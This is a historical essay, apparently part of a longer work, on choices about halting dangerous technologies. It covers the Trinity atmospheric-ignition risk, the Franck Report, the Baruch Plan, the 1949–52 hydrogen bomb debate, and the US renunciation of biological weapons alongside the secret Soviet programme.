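Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders were willing to take. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere.

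Bethe's dismissals of atmospheric ignition grew stronger over time. In a March 1946 article, he called the public's concern "very well taken", and Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". When Horgan interviewed him in 1991, he called the idea "absolute nonsense". James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, seems to have been less sure. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

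Whatever Compton told Buck, three in a million can't have been a measurement. If a calculation finds ignition impossible, the remaining risk is mainly that the calculation is wrong, and nobody had a good way to estimate that. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious error in the argument and, given such an error, a one in a thousand chance that the air would burn. The total risk would then be one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Ord cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test as a reason to take such errors seriously. American scientists assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

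Even an error of that size wouldn't have been enough to ignite the air at Trinity. The margin became thin only at temperatures tens of thousands of times higher than a bomb could produce in the open air. The physicists had good reason to think the test was safe, but they wanted the bomb to work, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their reasoning. Ord suggests that a second team could have done the calculation independently while another group looked for the strongest case against going ahead. Either step would have cost little compared with the rest of the project.

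The case for accepting the risk had also changed since 1942. If the air could burn, a German bomb could have ignited it too, so stopping the American project would have removed only part of the danger. That argument no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The remaining reason not to wait for better measurements was the war with Japan, since building a suitable accelerator to make them might have taken years.

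### The attempts to change course in 1945

The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, so its scientists had time to think about what would happen next. In June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. It was too late to prevent the bomb, so they proposed limiting its use. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that other countries would overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. It argued that keeping the science secret or buying up the world's uranium would gain only a little time. The committee recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would make it hard to trust America when it later proposed a ban.

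Franck and his colleagues also had an answer for people who thought a ban was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, they argued, America should delay it as long as possible by keeping rivals unsure whether a bomb could work. Using the first few weak bombs on Japan would end that uncertainty just before America could build up a large stock. The argument was clever, but it is hard to reconcile with their own proposal for a demonstration, which would have revealed the same secret.

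The Franck Report even addressed the sunk-cost objection that taxpayers would want a return on their money. It replied that the public didn't insist on using America's large stocks of poison gas, and that the plants could also produce power and radioactive materials in peacetime. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, had already raised the same concern with Leo Szilard, a member of the committee. Ord quotes Szilard's account of their meeting, in which Byrnes said that the project had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. That money was already gone, so all Byrnes could still avoid was embarrassment in Congress, which would have hurt the administration but was a very poor reason to bomb a city.

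Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides turned him away with a false excuse. A scientific panel of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence was asked to consider a demonstration. They concluded, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender. They may have been right about Japan, but Franck's main concern was whether the Soviet Union and others would trust America afterwards.

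Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They accepted that he might then have to use it. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after Trinity.

The Nuclear Museum's account of the petition's route is probably right, and it is more detailed than Ord's, which has the petition going through Byrnes, who opposed it. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, when Stimson was in Europe with Truman. Stimson's assistant marked it secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The scientists had to send their objection through Groves, who ran the project they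 were objecting to. The same archive file contains two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the date many of them left the project, which suggests that somebody meant to punish them.

### Handing the bomb to common control

In 1944 Bohr had made a more ambitious proposal, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it and invite it into a system of joint control. Roosevelt sent him to Churchill, who refused. Ord thinks America would have lost little by telling the Soviets, because their spies were already passing on the secrets, though neither Roosevelt nor Churchill knew that then.

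After the war the idea came back with official support. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, oversaw the drafting of a US proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who wrote most of it, and Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself, from mining to the production of bomb-grade material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The report rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors because the plants that make fuel for a power station can also make explosive for a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess at the owner's intentions. Verification would be much simpler if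 only the authority could mine uranium, because any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The authority would have had no army to defend its plants, so its designers planned to spread them among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have plants of their own. The government would still need time, perhaps a year or more, to turn the material into weapons. The plan aimed to make a breakout (a sudden return to forbidden work) obvious rather than impossible, and to give other countries a response window, the time they have to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

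Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country be able to escape punishment by using its veto in the UN Security Council. He thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. Acheson thought the addition would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance and add no safety, because punishing a great power would mean war, and other countries could decide on war with or without a council vote. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the council, where America's friends could easily outvote it.

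Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, which only America had, and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Arrangements for control would come afterwards.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries open their uranium deposits and nuclear work to the authority. | America destroys its bombs. |
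| Later step | America gives up its bombs. | Countries set up a system of control. |
| Position if the plan fails in between | The Soviet Union has exposed and halted its work, while America still has bombs. | America has no bombs, and nobody can check what Soviet laboratories are doing. |

Each side asked the other to take its biggest risk first. Alternating smaller steps might have helped, but some of what the two sides had to exchange was hard to divide. America could dismantle its ten or so bombs, but its scientists would still know how to build more. The Soviet Union couldn't take back a map of its uranium mines and secret laboratories after handing it over. It also had good reason to doubt American intentions, since the US Navy was testing atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet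 Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have worked. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that an agreement would have required. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a better offer would have changed Stalin's mind. In August 1945, before the Americans had proposed anything, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko (2008) agree about Stalin but think that Washington wasn't sincere either. In their view, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada turned American leaders against sharing control, and they expected Moscow to refuse Baruch's terms. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a study of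 the years 1944 to 1951, also finds that support for radical schemes of control can be broad but "tenuous and cynical".

The evidence about Stalin makes an agreement in 1946 look unlikely. Bohr's earlier proposal is harder to judge, because nobody made the offer while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and before Hiroshima had shown Stalin what he lacked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to the date Franck's committee had predicted. Within weeks, the American government was asking its scientific advisers whether to build a far more powerful one.

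## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955: advice to stop, and why it was overruled

On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet atomic test, an American plane collected a sample of radioactive air east of the Kamchatka peninsula, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. President Truman announced the Soviet test to the public on 23 September. Scientists had accurately predicted its timing in 1945, but most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and the news shocked them. Several physicists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, as fast as possible.

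A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion, mainly in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on size is what a plane or ship can carry. By 1949, American physicists had worked on the theory of the bomb, which they called the Super, for seven years at low priority without finding a design that worked. The United States had spent little on it, so sunk costs hardly mattered. People felt committed to it because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

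### What the advisers recommended

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even if the effort was "imaginative and concerted" (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But all eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and they thought it wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment.

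The committee objected to the scale of the destruction a hydrogen bomb would cause. A weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power, because a blast spreads upwards as well as outwards. A bomb that flattened hundreds of square miles would be useful mainly against cities. The committee advised against developing this weapon but wanted the rest of the nuclear weapons programme to go faster. It recommended making more atomic bombs, adapting them for the battlefield, and testing "boosters", which use a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

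The members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed an annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced", whatever the Soviets did. They doubted that American work on the bomb would deter the Soviets from doing the same, and argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America could reply to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. At his security hearing in 1954, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the annex "opposed the program". He rejected the reading, adopted by some later writers, that the committee had opposed only the hurry. But he added that the opposition could not have been permanent and unqualified, which is hard to reconcile with the word "never".

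Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a second annex, which called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to link a public renunciation of the bomb to an invitation for other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought America could probably detect another power's test even without inspectors. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

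The Fermi–Rabi proposal depended on the main report's point that no calculation or laboratory experiment could show that a design would work. A country would have to set off one full-scale explosion, perhaps several, to find out. A ban on tests would therefore have come close to a ban on usable weapons. Violations could probably have been detected, since the Americans had just detected a much smaller explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

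### The case for going ahead

Edward Teller had been arguing for the Super since the war. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that the most anyone could do was delay it by some years. He also thought governments would negotiate more sensibly once they knew how bad the weapon could be. In October 1949 he joined forces with the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners.

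Strauss (1949) gave the fullest statement of their case from inside the commission in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He also put the odds of success at better than even, but he thought the work might take only about two years, so the Soviets could be close to finishing if they had started early. He didn't expect "a government of atheists" to hold back for moral reasons. He thought the Kremlin wouldn't believe America if it renounced the bomb, and that if America later changed its mind during a crisis, the announcement might look like a threat of war. The commission had warned Truman that fallout from perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss replied that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

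Strauss made a good point about changing course later, and the majority had no answer to it. A public promise never to build a weapon makes it harder to respond if a rival builds one. Fermi and Rabi's version avoids most of the problem, because everyone would know in advance that a Soviet test would release America from its pledge.

McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in an essay in The New York Review of Books. The commissioners split three to two against the bomb, and Truman asked three men to advise him: Dean Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and couldn't see why the Soviets would follow an American example. Bundy agrees that neither scientist ever gave a solid reason why they would. The Joint Chiefs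 of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent Truman a paper through Johnson. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if America did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it, but they didn't ask for a crash programme. By 19 January Truman had decided that the paper "made good sense".

Truman met his three advisers for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." Truman publicly announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

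Truman's question couldn't settle the matter, because the committee had never denied that the Soviets might succeed. The disagreement was over what would happen if they succeeded first. In the stopping rule's terms, the Chiefs claimed that the risk would barely fall if America alone stopped, and that coming second would be a disaster. The advisers largely conceded the first claim but rejected the second, because America's atomic bombs could already do the same job. The strength of that reply depended on how many atomic bombs America had, and secrecy kept the number from most of the people the government consulted. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew it.

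Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options in front of him, a unilateral promise not to build the hydrogen bomb and a programme to build it. Nobody showed him a third option, which Bundy calls a thermonuclear test ban. Under it, each side could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have set off a large fusion explosion. The idea was Fermi and Rabi's, but nobody in the government asked them to develop it, and they didn't press it. Oppenheimer told Kennan that any plan less strict than the Baruch Plan would cause too much argument to be ready in time.

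### The proposal to postpone the first test

The idea came back in 1952, when the State Department set up a disarmament panel. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer and four others, including Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so his later essay partly defends a cause he had worked for.

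By then Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that seemed to allow explosions of any size. The first full test, code-named Mike, was due in the Pacific on 1 November, just before a presidential election in which Truman wasn't standing. Bush told Acheson that an outgoing president shouldn't make the world more dangerous for his successor without giving him a say. The panel proposed postponing Mike and seeking an agreement that neither side would test. It argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and spur them to match it, and that debris in the air might reveal part of the design. It added that hydrogen bombs would benefit the Soviets more, because America and its allies had more large cities to hit.

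Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, answered that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of their own. The danger of such a breakout depended on how quickly America could respond. America had needed 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and its planners expected to need about 18 more to produce the first usable weapons. If America had done no work before a Soviet test, and the Soviets also needed 18 months to get from their test to usable weapons, they could have been alone with the weapon for nearly three years. But in 1952 America had a device almost ready to fire, and if it had kept the device and the team ready, it could have answered a Soviet test within months. Nitze's objection is therefore strong against abandoning the work but much weaker against postponing the test, although it would have been hard to keep a team together for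 years with nothing to do.

The panel found almost no allies. In early September, according to a memorandum in the Truman Library (1952), its members were asking Acheson whether they should write a report at all, because they feared a leak. They wrote one, but the National Security Council dismissed it in October. Robert Lovett, by then secretary of defense, suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. He would have accepted a short delay until after the election if someone had found a technical reason, but the weather forecast favoured the original date and the Mike test went ahead.

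### What waiting would have cost

The physicist Herbert York, first director of Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared the two countries' tests and made the argument he expanded a year later in his book *The Advisors*.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield in TNT equivalent | Type |
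|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | True hydrogen bomb, but over 50 tons in weight and not a usable weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | The largest all-fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Mostly a fission bomb, with some fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | True hydrogen bomb, easily adapted for aircraft |
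| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | A few megatons | True hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time, because the first Soviet fusion test, Joe 4, came only nine months after Mike. That comparison depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The biography of the physicist Andrei Sakharov on sakharov.space counts Joe 4, which used his "layer cake" design, as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. But nobody could scale the layer cake up to many megatons, and King, a fission bomb that Hans Bethe had originally suggested as a substitute for the Super, was slightly more powerful than Joe 4. The Soviets didn't test a design like Mike's until three years after Mike, or 20 months after Bravo.

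York then supposed that America had held back while the Soviets carried on. Joe 4 would still have exploded in August 1953, its debris would have shown at once that it involved fusion, and America would have started a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, this would have produced a Mike-like explosion around April 1956. York thought it could have come as early as September 1955, because computers had improved and the booster tests would have provided data. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, between two months after the Americans and five months before them. In the case he thought most probable, they would have reached it only in 1957 or 1958, because no Mike test would have shown them that a better design existed.

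A five-month gap would have mattered little, since a country typically needs several years to get from a prototype to a large number of weapons. In 1955 America also had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, according to Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*

The weakest part of York's argument is the American timetable. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme. They had it in 1951 while working on the final calculations for a test that the government had ordered in response to the first Soviet bomb. If the idea had come a year later, the Soviets would have been about 17 months ahead in York's worst case. That gap is much less comfortable, but it is still short compared with the time needed to build an arsenal, and America could have destroyed Soviet cities with atomic bombs throughout.

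It is also uncertain how much Mike helped the Soviets. In a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2025, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that fallout from Mike may have revealed the key to the design, which is to compress the fusion fuel strongly. They found that British scientists had learned this from the fallout of the Soviet test of 1955. The Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of Mike's debris, and historians mostly think Soviet equipment wasn't good enough. If the fallout didn't help them, York's "most probable" delay depends on how much Mike encouraged them, which nobody can measure.

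Bundy accepts York's technical case but disagrees with him about the politics. He argues, probably correctly, that any president who had stayed out of the race and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. But much of that damage would have harmed the president and his party rather than the country's safety, and it would have been smaller if the Soviets had broken a public agreement rather than ignored a one-sided American promise.

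### How Stalin might have read restraint

York thought a delay would have been harmless and might have done some good. If neither side had found the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, the two leaders might have agreed to do without it. He put the odds of that well below even but thought such an agreement was worth a small risk.

Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, had no such hope for the Stalin years. He wrote, as quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake. Sakharov designed weapons and was not one of Stalin's advisers, but other evidence supports him. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War,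 1945-1962* describes how Stalin refused to compromise after Hiroshima because he feared that weakness would invite more pressure.

The Soviet programme had also grown before Truman made his decision. In 1948 Soviet leaders received a report on American hydrogen bomb research from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for them at Los Alamos. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, explains that the report was so detailed that they took it as proof of an intensive American effort. They added a second team of theorists, which included Sakharov, although the American work still had low priority. Since they had mistaken a minor project for a major one, they would hardly have believed an announcement that it had stopped.

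Sakharov's judgement is a strong objection to the majority's hope of leading by example, and to York's best case, at least until Stalin died in March 1953. It weakens York's main argument much less, because that argument already assumes that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. It also doesn't settle whether the Fermi–Rabi offer would have worked. Stalin might well have signed a test ban in bad faith and prepared a bomb in secret, but he would still have had to test it, and the Americans would probably have noticed.

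### When a rival is a good reason to continue

Stopping can be rational even when a rival is able to build the weapon, depending on how far ahead the rival could get before anyone noticed and what it could do with the lead. In 1950 America had a large stock of atomic bombs that could serve the same purpose, and it could expect a rival to need years to get from a first test to an arsenal, so a delay of a year or two carried little risk. The same delay would have been far more dangerous for the Soviet Union, which was behind and had hardly any atomic bombs. York went further in the preface to *The Advisors*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), and argued that America had driven the arms race faster than its own security required.

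Detection from a distance can let one side check a promise that it would otherwise have to take on trust. It would have allowed America to wait for evidence of Soviet progress instead of assuming the worst, and it required nothing that Stalin had already refused, such as foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all had hydrogen bombs by then, agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere and relied on the same kind of monitoring. They left underground tests out of the treaty because these were harder to detect from abroad and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The method suits a weapon that has to be tested in the open, but it is of little use against one that a country can develop and test indoors.

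## Biological weapons, 1969 to today: a state that left first, and a rival that cheated

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things produce. A country can make them in a building that looks like a vaccine plant, and the work doesn't send radioactive dust around the world. Monitoring from a distance, which might have policed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, is therefore little help against them. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without any promise from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them and secretly built the largest programme any country has had.

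### What the United States gave up

The American programme began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s the army had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a test site in the Utah desert. The army could fill weapons with the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, among other agents, and it kept fungi for destroying wheat and rice. In tests over the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live bacteria upwind of monkeys on barges, and many became infected. The United States already knew how to build these weapons, which had not been true of the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

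Much of the pressure to review the biological weapons programme came from an accident with nerve gas. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Utah site after a nerve gas test, and members of Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons together. Melvin Laird, the new secretary of defense, recommended a review in spring 1969. According to the summaries of declassified papers in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes. Treating them separately made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

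On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, limit its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation, and dispose of its biological weapons. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in Public Papers of the Presidents, he warned that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States kept its chemical weapons but promised not to use them first. Kissinger's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also required a yearly review of the remaining biological research.

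The announcement didn't settle whether the United States would give up toxins, because officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. A toxin is a poison made by a living thing. It isn't alive and can't spread from person to person, but the army produced its toxins by growing bacteria. If Nixon had kept them, the United States would have had to keep a germ factory running, and no foreign government could have been sure what it was making. In February 1970 he renounced toxins too, however they were produced. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

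### Why it made sense to leave first

The policy review found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. Victims take days to fall ill, so germs can't stop an advancing army. Sunlight and shifting winds make the results hard to predict, and a contagious disease could spread back to the attacker's own troops or allies. Germs might kill huge numbers of people in undefended cities, but the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons.

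Biological weapons were more useful to countries that had no nuclear weapons, because germs are cheap to grow and the methods are easy to copy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed this point in 1969 on his acquaintance Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Every American advance showed other countries what was possible and made the weapons seem more respectable. As one of the strongest countries, the United States had more to lose than almost any other if mass killing became cheap.

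A germ arsenal added very little to American power, but it could have given a much weaker state the means to threaten an American city. It was therefore consistent to call the weapon both militarily useless and a terrible danger.

In the stopping rule's terms, B was small because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose, and K was small because the plants were easy to close or convert. Suppose a major attack or accident would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the arsenal was worth 1 unit, and closing it down would mean losing 1 more. Leaving would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why Nixon didn't need a Soviet promise. Ending the risk of an American accident and slowing the weapon's spread to other countries could be enough.

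Giving up its biological weapons unilaterally would have been a mistake for the United States if it had made a Soviet germ attack much more likely. Nixon's answer to that risk, as his speechwriter William Safire remembered it, was "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." But an epidemic can look natural, and no president would launch nuclear missiles over an outbreak of uncertain origin. Keeping the germs wouldn't have solved that problem, because the United States would also have needed proof of an attack before retaliating with them.

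Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument in 1949, that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs, but Truman rejected the argument. Nixon's decision was easier because he had a far larger nuclear arsenal and a defense secretary who supported the change. He also hedged by keeping the defensive research, which preserved some of the expertise the country would need if it had misjudged the danger.

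### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in 1975, and now has 189 members.

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not build weapons or equipment for delivering them. The main ban doesn't mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited in war, but the members declared in 1996 that the convention covers it. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of reports on the treaty's meetings, calls this purpose-based approach the general purpose criterion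 and notes that diplomats rarely mention it directly. Its great strength is that it applies to germs nobody has discovered or made yet. But it also makes a violation depend largely on purpose, which an outsider can't determine by examining the germs alone.

The treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had tried to solve this problem in 1946. The British draft had at least allowed the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons, but the negotiators removed that provision.

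A member of the BWC may withdraw if extraordinary events connected with the treaty have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and describe those events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares such clauses as models for a possible AI treaty. No country has withdrawn from the BWC. A country that wanted biological weapons would have revealed this by withdrawing, but could stay in and cheat with little risk of exposure.

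### The programme Moscow built

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928 and divides it into two generations. The first used germs found in nature. The second, which Soviet leaders decided to start some time between 1969 and 1971, was to use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. In 1974, American biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with the same technique because they feared an accident.

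Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. Biopreparat and its military partners employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes one group that tried to alter the surface of germs so that standard tests wouldn't detect them. Another group tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that killing the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. Not every project succeeded. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found, for example, that the Soviets never completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18 missile, contrary to some popular accounts.

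In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city but couldn't prove it. Meselson found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he couldn't take a team there until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They interviewed survivors and relatives to learn where each patient had been during the day, and mapped these places. Most lay in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat wouldn't have produced this pattern.

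The team used weather records to work out the date. Some of the dead had attended a course for army reservists that began in the strip on Monday 2 April, and the wind that day blew along the line from the laboratory towards the victims. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that people had breathed the spores in rather than eaten them. In *Science* in 1994, Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the laboratory had released a cloud of spores, which they estimated weighed between a few milligrams and a gram.

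*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) attributes the accident to a filter that a worker had removed and the next shift hadn't replaced. Ken Alibek was a senior manager of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He wasn't at Sverdlovsk in 1979, so his account is second-hand, but it fits the map.

The secret came out mainly through defectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal papers that show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the cover story while Britain and the United States protested. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted that the programme had broken the treaty and ordered an end to it. Russian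 officials have since gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive. The main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, so nobody abroad can say with confidence how much of the programme survived.

### Did American deception encourage the Soviets?

Nixon's decision could persuade Moscow only if Moscow believed it, and American intelligence agencies had given the Soviets reasons to doubt it. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general secretly working for the Americans, passed his own side false reports implying that the United States had a hidden biological weapons programme. The Americans presumably wanted the Soviets to waste money chasing it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake".

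The deception could have influenced the Soviet decision, since it took place in the late 1960s and the decision came between 1969 and 1971. But Soviet leaders were inclined to distrust an American renunciation anyway, and FAS reports only that the false information may have reinforced a belief they already held. All the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, so there is no way to check whether anyone who made it had read Polyakov's reports or acted on them.

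Zilinskas gives other reasons for the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and leading biologists realised they could get the armed forces to pay for genetic engineering by presenting it as a source of weapons. They would have lobbied for this without Polyakov, though a supposed American programme gave them a convenient argument.

Real American secrecy made matters worse. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, despite Nixon's order to destroy such material. The amount was too small for a military arsenal, but it showed that even the president couldn't ensure his own government obeyed him. Alibek wrote that he believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found nothing. Similar visits in the 1970s might have weakened the argument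 for Biopreparat, although Soviet leaders who wanted the weapons for other reasons could have ignored the findings.

### Was the treaty a mistake?

Critics of the BWC can argue that it helped the Soviet Union hide its cheating. The treaty allowed peaceful and protective research, which gave Biopreparat a ready explanation for its laboratories. Western governments also failed to watch closely. Nixon had promised that American intelligence would monitor other countries' programmes carefully, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge what it learned about Soviet work in the 1970s to be "meager and often of dubious value".

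Nixon, however, had already decided to give up American biological weapons, so the treaty didn't cause the United States to disarm. It also didn't start the Soviet programme, which was more than forty years old, and the decision to expand that programme seems to have come before the treaty was open for signature. The critics' best argument is that an unverified promise made Western governments complacent about vaccines and intelligence. That is a good reason to keep up defences after signing, but a weak reason to keep biological weapons.

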